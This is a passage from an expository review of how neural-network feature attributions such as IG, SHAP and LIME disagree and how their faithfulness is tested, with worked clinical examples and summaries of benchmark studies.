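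The approach also covers only additive and kernel regression and random forests, not neural networks, whose Rashomon sets may be too large to search. It considers one model class at a time, and the choice of error limit is partly arbitrary. It is also unsuitable for auditing a deployed model. If a hospital's model relies heavily on ethnicity but other good models don't, ethnicity would drop out of the shared ordering, even though the model's reliance on it affects the hospital's patients.

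### Training a model so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, address disagreement between methods by changing the model. Their technique, PEAR, trains a neural network to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

where λ sets the importance of agreement. Disagreement falls as the Pearson and rank correlations between two attribution methods rise. The researchers used the gradient and IG as the pair, because the training process can differentiate both.

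The PEAR experiments used three non-medical tables with six or seven features each. On California housing data with λ = 0.5, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and IG ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, for example from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. Random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs.

The cost in accuracy was small on two tables and more significant on the third. The figures below are percentages of correct classifications.

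| Table | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | PEAR, λ = 0.5 | PEAR, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity prices | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

On the housing data, setting λ to 0.5 removed half of the network's advantage over logistic regression, and setting it to 0.75 removed nearly three-quarters. An analyst might then prefer logistic regression, whose weights are much easier to inspect.

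PEAR may increase agreement by making the network more linear. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so it exactly matches IG if IG is the average gradient along the path, as Schwarzschild and colleagues describe it. Their results suggest that they left out the usual multiplication by the difference from the baseline, which would explain why the gradient and IG already agreed on 87% of pairs before PEAR, whereas Krishna and colleagues had found strong disagreement between them.

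The researchers tested this by fitting a linear function to the network's logits on random flat slices through the data. As λ increased, the fit improved and the contour lines of the logits became straighter. They then trained networks without PEAR but with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The linear fit improved by a similar amount, but agreement between methods hardly changed. They concluded that linearity alone is not enough to produce agreement.

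The networks with weight decay in this control experiment may not have been as linear as they seemed, because the researchers measured the error of the linear fit in logits without adjusting for how widely the logits varied. Weight decay tends to shrink logits, which reduces this error even if the function is just as curved as before.

The conclusion is still plausible, because some methods can disagree even when the model is linear. For example, the gradient and SHAP can rank its features in opposite orders, as in the example of the two investments.

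PEAR could also have increased agreement by making explanations meaningless, so the researchers added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often any of them ranked among the top five features. In most cases, this happened about as often as without PEAR, or less often, but for SHAP on the housing data it rose from 9% to 20%. Random rankings would put at least one of these columns in the top five more than 98% of the time, so the explanations still carried information.

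An analyst who uses PEAR can't treat agreement between attribution methods as an independent check on an explanation, because PEAR's training rewards that agreement. The PEAR experiments measured agreement between methods on the same network, so they don't show whether two PEAR networks trained with different seeds would rank a patient's features similarly.

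## Tests of whether an attribution is faithful to its model

Agreement between methods cannot show that an attribution is right, so researchers also test attributions against the model itself. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, whether or not it matches doctors' rankings or the causes of alarms. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that nobody would need an attribution method if the correct scores were already known. Every test therefore needs a substitute for those scores. A substitute can often expose a bad attribution, but it rarely settles which of two reasonable ones is right, because it usually matches one attribution's definition of importance better than the other's.

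### Deleting the top features

The most common tests delete the features that an explanation ranks highest:

1. Rank a patient's features by attribution.
2. Replace the top k features with other values and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the unchanged model on the altered row.
4. Average the size of the change in output over many patients and replacements.

One version, PGI (prediction gap on important features), is the average of |f(x) − f(x̃)|, where x̃ is the row x with its important features altered. An attribution with a larger gap counts as more faithful. PGU alters the unimportant features instead, so a smaller gap is better.

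Deletion can show that an explanation is related to the model's behavior. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, deleting the top 20% of features lowered the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random ranking, which is good evidence that the explanation was not random. But two conflicting explanations can both beat a random ranking, so this comparison doesn't establish which is more faithful.

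The answer depends on the replacement values. In the two-feature network from earlier, the patient (4, 1) has an output of 2. IG ranked x1 first with the baseline (0, 0) and x2 first with the baseline (3.5, 0). A deletion test gives these results:

| Replacement values | Output after replacing x1 | Output after replacing x2 | Feature with the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | x1 |
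| (3.5, 0) | 1.5 | 3 | x2 |

Each ranking scores better when the test uses the same baseline that was used to compute that ranking. The analyst therefore can't use the test to decide between the two baselines, because running it requires choosing one first.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves that this happens even with linear models. Gradient times input and IG get the best possible score when the test replaces features with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1. The example of the two investments shows why. Their total is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, so setting each to zero removes 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, which matches the order of the contributions. Adding noise to each changes the total by half its slope on average, or 0.525 and 5 dollars, which matches the order of the slopes.

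A deletion test replaces the features with the highest attributions first. When this test was run on an image classifier, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed with the choice of replacement values. The insertion test starts with an input made only of replacement values and restores the top features first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80% of the score came from images that were far from anything in the training data. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic. Patient tables have the same problem, because replacing systolic but not diastolic blood pressure can produce an impossible combination.

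The clinical benchmark in which IG beat DeepLIFT in eight of nine cases was a deletion test, so other replacement values might have given a different result.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong the effect can be. It compares LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, a form of occlusion that replaces each feature with its mean, on 32 datasets. One of its faithfulness tests perturbs features and compares the changes in output with the attribution scores, so feature ablation is nearly certain to do well. On this test, where 1 is perfect, feature ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 on cases that every model classified correctly, depending on how accurate the models were. KernelSHAP averaged 0.28 to 0.57 and LIME −0.08 to 0.28.

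Pereira and colleagues suspected that the similar procedures had inflated feature ablation's score. They also ran a test that replaces features cumulatively, from most to least important. In that test, the three methods' averages differed by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of feature ablation's large lead disappeared.

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) has a similar overlap, because its deletion test used the same replacement strategy as all of its explanation methods except Mask Learning. Three of the other methods had closely matching fidelity scores, but Mask Learning's were very different. This could mean that Mask Learning explains the model differently, or only that it handles deleted columns differently.

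### Faithfulness tests that disagree

Different tests may rank the same explanations differently. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, studied this on one simulated and four public tables, none medical. They trained a linear model and a dense network on each table and explained them with DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP and IG, using four baselines for each method. They also included random explanations.

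They then ranked the explanations with PGI and two other metrics. The ablation score measures how quickly the model's performance falls as features are altered in order of importance. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of the others. Rank correlations showed little agreement between the metrics, and the researchers concluded that users could not tell whether they had chosen the right method and baseline.

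More encouragingly, PGI and the ablation score picked the same top three combinations of method and baseline, in the same order, on all five tables. Bottleneck distance mostly picked others, but it measures how similar an explanation is to the other candidates. As Barr and colleagues acknowledge, it has no built-in measure of faithfulness, and it would probably select a bad explanation if most candidates were bad. However, PGI and the ablation score both alter features, which may be why they agree.

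The researchers also checked the metrics themselves. They took the correct explanations for a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between rows, so that more and more people had someone else's explanation. A good metric should show steadily worse results, but only the ablation score did.

PGI also depended heavily on its settings. For a network that detects spam from 57 features, the IG baseline with the best PGI score changed as k increased, first after 11 features and again after 41. When Gaussian noise replaced the feature values, a random explanation scored higher than IG with a median baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. They recommend using several metrics and reporting where the metrics disagree.

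More metrics will not resolve the conflict if they test different claims, which is the argument of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They compare eight tests and sort them by what each assumes an explanation to be claiming:

| Claim | Tests |
|---|---|
| The scores predict how the output changes | infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
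| The output depends on the top features | comprehensiveness, area over the deletion curve, PGI |
| The top features are enough, or the rest hardly matter | sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests can favor different explanations of the same prediction, even when both results describe the model correctly. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to a patient's risk for high lactate, low blood pressure or both, and 0.3 for being over 75. A patient with all three has a risk of 0.9. One explanation ranks lactate first, and another ranks age first. The comprehensiveness test deletes the top feature and measures how far the risk falls. It favors age, because deleting age lowers the risk to 0.6, while deleting lactate changes nothing as low blood pressure still adds the 0.6. The sufficiency test keeps only the top feature. It favors lactate, which alone gives a risk of 0.6, compared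 with 0.3 for age.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone states what the explanation claims, and that the analyst should choose a test that fits this claim. A list of scores does not specify the claim, because people can read it as a prediction of changes in the model's output, a ranking or a selection of the main reasons.

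A case study by Shanklin and colleagues shows how easy it is to construct a faithfulness test on which a given method always scores highest. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a test that ranks possible notices to an applicant in exactly the same order as this procedure. The procedure would therefore always get the top score, even if the reference applicant was a poor choice.

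### Removing features and retraining

A model's output may collapse after a deletion because the altered row looks like nothing in the training data, even if the deleted features were unimportant. In 2018, Hooker and colleagues introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to separate the two causes:

1. Calculate attributions for every row in the training and test data.
2. Replace the top share of each row's features, such as 10% or 50%, with the column average.
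3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data, several times with different seeds.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data. A steeper fall means a better ranking.

In image experiments, removing a random 90% of each image's pixels cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the drop occurred because the original network had not been trained on images like these. Under the stricter test, which includes retraining, the plain gradient and IG did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

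They also simulated a table with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Removing features in that order without retraining the model still lowered its accuracy quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

But ROAR measures how well a new model can do without the deleted features, whereas the attribution describes the old model. This difference matters for patient tables, which have many redundant columns. Suppose two columns always have the same value and the original model uses only the first. A faithful attribution gives that column all the credit. After the first column is removed, the new model uses the second and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every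 redundant column is gone, and recommend testing many levels of removal to detect this.

Remove-and-retrain tests can also give a faithful attribution a poor score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) uses a table with two independent yes/no features, x1 and x2, where the outcome always equals x1. A badly trained model might rely on x2, and a faithful attribution would show this. But a model retrained without x2 still has x1 and predicts perfectly, so the attribution gets a poor score. An explanation that always names x1 gets the best possible score, even though it contains no information about the model.

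Song and colleagues found a related problem in experiments on images. Blurring an attribution map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model. *GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction between the two kinds of test, describing deletion as a measure of a particular model and ROAR as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset.

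Retraining can also let a model learn from which values were removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. In a patient table, an explanation might rank lactate first mainly for high-risk patients. If the test then replaces lactate with its average for those patients, the retrained model could learn to associate that exact value with high risk. Removing the same columns for every patient avoids this, but then the test can evaluate only global attributions.

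### Synthetic data with known effects

Researchers who write the formula that generates the data can compare attributions directly with the effects in that formula. Koenen and Wright did this in simulations with additive effects, and Reynolds and Pan added artificial genetic variants to real data for the same reason.

In May 2026, Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, published a tabular benchmark of this kind together with a new attribution method, which gave the paper its name. The author was therefore testing his own method against its competitors. AGOP stands for average gradient outer product, a matrix that summarises the model's gradients over the training data:

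M = (1/n) × Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for training row i. The method keeps only the strongest directions in M, those with an eigenvalue above 1% of the largest, and calls the result M_K. For a new row x with gradient g and the average row x′ as its baseline, the score of feature j is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × (g·M_K)ⱼ

This method is gradient times input with a filter on the gradient. The filter assumes that directions which matter for many rows are signal and the rest are mostly noise. The method then takes the absolute values of the scores and scales them to add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

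Each of the three synthetic tasks has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, five features determine the class. In the sparse nonlinear task, five features act through squares, sines, cosines and products. In the interaction task, six features act mainly through products. The other features in each task are noise. For each task, Katakam trained the same type of dense network with four different seeds and measured the rank correlation between the method's scores and the true scores, the share of the true top features that the method found, and the share of the total score that went to noise features.

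| Method | Rank correlation: linear | Rank correlation: sparse | Rank correlation: interaction | Noise share: linear | Noise share: sparse | Noise share: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| IG | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |
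| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |

AGOP-IxG had the best result in every column. It also took at most 0.1 seconds per dataset, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP. In finding the top features, LIME was slightly ahead on the linear task (0.915 against 0.895), SHAP led by 0.001 on the sparse task, and AGOP-IxG led on the interaction task.

The rank correlations understate how well the methods performed. In the linear task, the true scores of the 15 noise features are all exactly zero, but a method applied to a trained network will give them slightly different scores. Because of these ties, even a method that ranked the five real features perfectly could reach only about 0.76. AGOP-IxG and LIME therefore both did well on that task.

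A more serious problem is that, in the two nonlinear tasks, the benchmark defines the true score as the gradient of the formula times the input, which is the form that AGOP-IxG builds on. One class in the sparse task depends on sin(x0) + x1². When x0 is about 1.57, the sine is at its peak of 1 and its slope is zero, so x0's true score is zero under this definition. IG with a baseline of zero would give x0 a score of 1, because the sine rose from 0 to 1. The benchmark counts this as an error, although 1 is x0's correct contribution relative to that baseline. Plain gradient times input did not do especially well, so this definition can't fully explain AGOP-IxG's lead.

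The true scores also describe the formula rather than the trained network. On a linear network with an average baseline, IG would match the true scores of the linear task exactly. IG's actual correlation was 0.559, which suggests that the network had learned something other than the formula. The networks in the nonlinear tasks classified every training row correctly even though the labels contained random noise, so they had probably learned to use some noise features. A faithful attribution should give those features credit, but doing so lowers its benchmark score. Katakam excluded misclassified rows for a similar reason, but a network can also use noise in rows that it classifies correctly.

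On real data there was no clear winner. Katakam applied ROAR to a table of incomes and a table of credit card defaults, removing up to half of the columns. The result is the area under the accuracy curve, and lower is better:

| Method | Income | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| Gradient times input | 0.394 | 0.383 |
| LIME | 0.395 | 0.374 |
| SHAP | 0.397 | 0.376 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.401 | 0.379 |

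AGOP-IxG came last on the income data and third on the credit data, but the gaps in area are at most about 0.009. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features and that ROAR tests global rankings, while AGOP-IxG is meant for individual predictions. The test also had little power to distinguish good rankings, because removing the supposedly best columns hardly lowered accuracy on the income data. Dividing the areas by the range of 0.5 gives average accuracies of 79% to 80%, compared with 81.5% for the full table. The test also included no random ranking for comparison.

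### Small changes to the input

Another group of tests checks whether similar patients get similar explanations. The researcher changes a row slightly, explains it again and measures how much the new scores differ from the original ones. Average sensitivity is the mean difference over many such changes, and max-sensitivity is the largest.

Adding random noise to a record can turn a yes/no value into 0.03 or produce an impossible combination of measurements. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) therefore generate neighbours that resemble the real data, and use them to test DeepLIFT, IG and LRP on eight tabular datasets.

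A stable explanation is easier to use, but stability doesn't show that it is faithful. A method that gave every patient the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. A faithful method's scores also sometimes have to change abruptly. For instance, the gradient of the example network jumps at the threshold because the network starts responding there. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses max-sensitivity to measure robustness and a separate measure for faithfulness.

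In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, LIME's explanations were the most stable on average in most settings, but they scored lowest on the main faithfulness test. LIME's average sensitivities were 0.12 to 0.45, compared with 0.99 to 1.40 for KernelSHAP. Some of KernelSHAP's instability probably comes from sampling, since the researchers used only 200 altered rows per explanation for tables that averaged 93 features.

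### Randomising the model's weights

A faithful explanation should change if the model changes. To test this, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, usually one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recompute the explanations for the same inputs. If the explanations barely change, they must depend mostly on the input or the network's architecture.

Failing this test is a reason to reject a method, but passing it proves little. IG and DeepLIFT could both give completely different attributions when the weights change and still contradict each other about the trained model. A method that turned the weights into meaningless scores could also pass.

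Some similarity between attributions from trained and random networks can also be legitimate. A patient with an extremely high lactate may have a large absolute IG score for lactate even in a random network, because IG multiplies the network's slope by the large difference from the baseline. Comparisons of absolute scores on a patient table need to allow for this.

### Four tests on electrocardiograms

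*Signal or noise* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest set of such tests in medicine. The researchers used 873,710 electrocardiograms from a hospital in Utrecht, each reduced to one representative heartbeat. The inputs were signals from eight leads, not tables. For each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, the researchers trained ten convolutional networks with different random seeds. They used nearly all of the recordings for training and tested 12 attribution methods on 1,351 recordings from 250 patients.

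The networks were very accurate, with an average area under the ROC curve above 0.95 for every diagnosis. This measure is the probability that a model ranks a patient with the diagnosis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Correlations between methods from different families were low. Among methods that compare the input with a baseline, they ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. As on tabular data, methods with similar formulas agreed more.

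The next test applied each method to networks trained with different seeds. For most methods, the average correlation between attribution maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. The lowest was 0.29, for Guided GradCAM, which uses a convolutional network's internal maps, and the highest was 0.82, for SmoothGrad. Arends and colleagues cite implementation invariance and treat the low consistency as a weakness of the methods. But that property requires equal attributions only for networks that compute the same function, and ten accurate networks can compute different functions.

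The researchers also randomised the weights of one network trained to detect atrial fibrillation. Correlations with the original attribution maps fell to nearly zero for most methods, but stayed higher for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that passes back only positive signals.

Finally, they altered the highest-ranked 30% of each signal in steps of 1%, replacing each point with a value interpolated from its neighbours plus a little noise. They did not retrain the networks.

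| Method | Area under the ROC curve after altering 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| DeepSHAP, gradient times input, plain gradient | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| GradCAM | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad was the most consistent method across networks and the best at finding points that affected performance, but its maps kept some similarity to the originals when the weights were random. Its consistency and this remaining similarity may be connected, because a method that responds partly to the signal's shape will give similar maps for different networks, including random ones. Its success in the deletion test may also be partly due to the added noise, since Picard and colleagues proved that noise favours SmoothGrad and the plain gradient in linear models.

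Arends and colleagues conclude that people should use attribution maps as exploratory tools and check them for each task. Their numerical results do not transfer directly to patient tables. Neighbouring points in a signal are nearly interchangeable, so two maps that highlight the same wave a few milliseconds apart can have a low correlation. A table has no such neighbours, although it often has several columns for one vital sign.

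### Averaging the explanations

If no test can choose between two explanations, an analyst might combine them. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, developed a way to do this and tried it on neural networks for eight datasets, including one on heart disease and one on liver disease. The method has four steps:

1. Explain a patient's prediction with several methods, such as LIME, SHAP and IG.
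2. Convert each method's scores to ranks, so that their different scales do not matter.
3. Give each method a confidence weight according to how well it agrees with the others. This can be the overlap of their top features, or how similarly they place the patient relative to others with similar explanations.
4. Average the ranks using these weights.

AGREE did at least as well as a plain average of ranks on seven of the eight datasets for local explanations, but it brought no real improvement for global ones.

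The researchers tested the combined scores on a separate predictor instead of the model they were explaining. They used the scores as feature weights in this predictor, which finds the five most similar patients and predicts from their outcomes. This test has the same flaw as ROAR. If the original model relied on a useless column, a faithful explanation would give that column a high weight and make the separate predictor worse.

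Weighting by agreement also favours groups of methods with similar formulas, such as variants of IG, over a single method that correctly gives a different result. Vascotto and colleagues combine rankings from DeepLIFT, IG and LRP, which are at least more closely related to each other than slopes are to contributions. They also require that a combined explanation never count as more robust than its most robust component.

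Even a fair average can be meaningless if the methods measure different things. In the example of the two investments, x1 contributes more to the total, but x2 has the steeper slope. Averaging the two rankings gives both investments a rank of 1.5, which suggests that they are equally important, even though they differ both in how much of the total they provide and in the return on one more dollar.

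The same applies to absent features. For the model that used systolic pressure but not mean arterial pressure, the Shapley values were (2, 0) with marginal absence and (1.1, 0.9) with conditional absence. Their average, (1.55, 0.45), gives credit to mean arterial pressure, which the model ignores, so it is no use for an audit. It also understates how much information the two columns share.

Averaging makes sense for repeated estimates of the same quantity, such as several KernelSHAP runs with the same model, patient and baseline rows. Those runs differ only through sampling error, which averaging reduces.

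## What an attribution shows about a model's reasoning

People who read an attribution chart may conclude that the model uses a feature, that it ignores another, that changing a feature would change the prediction, or that the model reasons as a doctor would. These claims need different evidence, and a score that supports one may be no evidence for another.

### "The model uses this feature"

If a column gets a nonzero score from IG, or from Shapley values with marginal absence, the model's output depends on that column, provided the calculation is exact. If the output never depended on lactate, its gradient with respect to lactate would be zero all along IG's path, and replacing the patient's lactate with the baseline's would never change the output. Shapley values with conditional absence can give a nonzero score to a column the model ignores, because that column is correlated with one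 the model uses. KernelSHAP and LIME can also give an unused column a small score through sampling error.

A model can use a feature that has no relation to the outcome because the feature helps to interpret another one. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) discuss such features, called suppressor variables, in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. One of their examples is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may subtract the part of the reading that age explains.

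Suppose normal systolic pressure is 100 + 0.5 × age, and a model's risk score is the patient's pressure minus that normal value. An 80-year-old with a pressure of 150 scores 10. The baseline is a 50-year-old with a pressure of 125, who scores 0. Blood pressure gets an attribution of +25 and age gets −15. The model does use age, but a reader could easily conclude that old age protects against the disease, even though the disease is equally common at every age.

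According to Haufe and colleagues, IG, LRP, LIME and both marginal and conditional SHAP all assign nonzero scores to suppressors. This complicates audits of sensitive columns. A nonzero score for ethnicity may mean that the model treats ethnicity as a risk factor, or that the model uses ethnicity to remove an irrelevant difference between groups from another measurement. An auditor cannot tell which from the score alone, and would also have to check whether ethnicity is associated with the outcome and whether the predictions differ between groups.

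### "The model does not use that feature"

A score of zero is weaker evidence than a nonzero score. IG gives a feature zero whenever the patient's value equals the baseline's, as with average lactate values. Researchers often average absolute SHAP values over many patients and drop the features with the smallest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail even if a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero for every patient.

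A small example shows how. Suppose a hospital has three equally common kinds of patient, described by two features. The model gives these scores:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 4 (no such patients) |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | −1 (no such patients) |
| x1 = 2 | 0 (no such patients) | 2 |

Patients with x2 = 0 score either 0 or 1 depending on x1, so the model uses x1. Yet the marginal SHAP value of x1 is zero for all three kinds of patient. For the patient (0, 0), adding x1 first raises the expected output from 1 to 4/3, and adding it last lowers the output from 1/3 to 0, so the two changes cancel. The 4/3 comes entirely from the model's score of 4 for a combination of x1 and x2 that no patient has.

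Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the table separately before running SHAP, so that SHAP also explains rows with the missing combinations of values. In the example, this raises the average absolute SHAP value of x1 from 0 to 0.44. They prove that a small average on the shuffled table justifies dropping the feature, even when KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values poorly. A large average does not guarantee that the feature matters for real patients, since it may come entirely from rows that match no real patient.

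Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident, but someone could design a model to produce it. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks in which a model discriminates against real people but behaves harmlessly on the artificial rows that LIME and KernelSHAP use.

A more direct check is to give every patient the same value of the feature and rerun the model. Setting x1 to 1 changes the score of the patient (0, 0) from 0 to 1, which shows that the model depends on x1. To find out whether it could stop collecting x1, the hospital would need to retrain the model without that column and compare the accuracy, though the result would describe the new model rather than the old one.

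### "Changing this feature would change the prediction"

Sarpong and Commey found published papers that treat a feature's attribution as the amount the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that many attributions can fail to show even whether the prediction would rise or fall.

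The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as IG and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The theorem also requires a moderately rich model class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Consider two models that use only lactate, a baseline lactate of 1 and a patient with a lactate of 4:

| Lactate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
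|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's risk score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Model B's risk score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Both scores rise from 0 at the baseline to 3 for the patient, so by completeness lactate gets an attribution of 3 in both models. But lowering the patient's lactate to 3.5 would lower the score in model A and raise it in model B.

Two models can behave differently near a patient and still receive identical attributions. Completeness causes this problem because it only requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and the baseline. Linearity extends the problem to larger models. If we add the same function of age and blood pressure, however complicated, to both models, their attributions change by the same amounts and remain identical.

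The model class has to be rich enough to contain both shapes. The class of linear models is not, because a straight line that rises between the baseline and the patient also rises at the patient.

Suppose an analyst who sees the score of 3 concludes, with probability p, that lowering lactate would lower the risk. The analyst is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, as they would for someone who guessed without seeing the explanation. In this sense, Bilodeau and colleagues say that complete and linear methods "can provably fail to improve on random guessing". Their results also cover finding features that a model uses for spurious reasons and advising people how to get a different decision.

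An analyst can instead test the model directly by changing the feature and rerunning the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such repeated evaluations can outperform complex attribution methods. One extra run at a lactate of 3.5 distinguishes model A from model B. In a real patient table, the analyst should also adjust the columns derived from lactate, such as its maximum, to avoid testing a combination of values that no patient could have.

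### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem describes a worst case over a class of models, so attributions may still be useful for some models a hospital might train. If the analyst knows that the predicted risk never falls as lactate rises, model B is impossible and the ambiguity disappears. But the analyst would then also know the direction of the change without any attribution.

The theorem also does not cover methods that lack completeness or linearity. The plain gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it correctly gives the direction in which each model's score responds to a small change in lactate. But it can mislead about large changes. Model B's gradient suggests that lowering lactate raises the risk, but lowering it to 1 would reduce the score from 3 to 0.

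Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give more general conditions in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other patients that was possible given only the model's class and its prediction for this patient. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if the slope is limited and cannot change too quickly. For example, if the slope with respect to lactate is 1 at the patient's value and changes by at most 0.5 per unit, raising lactate by one unit must raise the output by 0.75 to 1.25.

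SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, no matter how many patients are explained. It is informative for trees of limited depth, but the proof requires a sample of about 2ᴷ patients for trees of depth K. That is only 32 patients at a depth of five. The result offers little reassurance about boosted trees, because 500 boosted trees of depth six are equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 3,000. The proof could then require about 2³⁰⁰⁰ patients, a number with more than 900 digits.

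This standard is also very strict in that it counts only conclusions that are certain. Günther and colleagues leave very probable conclusions to future research, though such conclusions would often be enough for an analyst looking for errors in a model.

Some summaries overstate the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties, which omits the theorem's conditions on the method and the model class. They conclude that disagreement among methods is therefore mathematically unavoidable, but this does not follow. In the lactate example, every complete method gives a score of 3, so the methods agree and still fail to show the direction of the change.

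*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem about conflicting rankings of two correlated features with equal effects. For any model in which one feature ranks higher, there is an equally accurate mirror-image model in which the other ranks higher. Switching from marginal to conditional SHAP does not resolve this conflict, though it can help if the features have different effects. The theorem compares equally accurate models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues study what an attribution reveals about a single model.

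### "The model reasons as a doctor would"

Attributions provide the least support for claims about a model's reasoning. A doctor and a model may both rely on lactate but use it differently. The model might respond to the amount of lactate, to a threshold, or to a filled-in value indicating that nobody ordered the test. Arends and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in electrocardiograms. When a method highlights the T wave, it doesn't show whether the model used the wave's height, its shape, or the length of the QT interval, which ends with that wave.

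A doctor who compares the chart with their own expectations might wrongly reject the blood pressure model because old age seems protective, or accept a bad model because its top features look sensible. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not help people and AI perform better together. In one, people tended to accept the AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct.

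Analysts can test more specific versions of the claim. For example, a doctor could state that the predicted risk should never fall when lactate rises from 2 to 6 and nothing else changes. Analysts can then run the model on many pairs of patients that differ only in this way. If the model passes, it behaves as the doctor expects in those cases, though possibly for different reasons.

A generalised additive model makes more of the reasoning visible, because it adds up a separate curve for each feature and a doctor can inspect every curve. Marginal SHAP recovers these curves exactly, apart from a constant:

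φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ over the population

Here gⱼ is the curve for feature j. SHAP therefore works well on these models but shows little that the curves don't already show. Haufe and colleagues warn that nobody can interpret even a simple model without knowing how the features in its training data relate to each other. In the blood pressure example, the curve for age slopes downwards, and a doctor would need to know that the model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

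### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if the methods would probably have disagreed had the conclusion been false. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model relies on lactate, meaning that altering lactate changes its predictions by more than some chosen amount. Imagine that lactate reaches a method's top five in 90% of models that rely on it and in 60% of those that do not. The second figure could easily be that high in a table with few columns. If the analyst starts with a probability of 50%, seeing lactate in the top five raises it only to

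(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 60%

If a second method with the same rates and independent errors also put lactate in the top five, the probability would rise to 69%. It would stay at 60% if the second method always gave the same result as the first.

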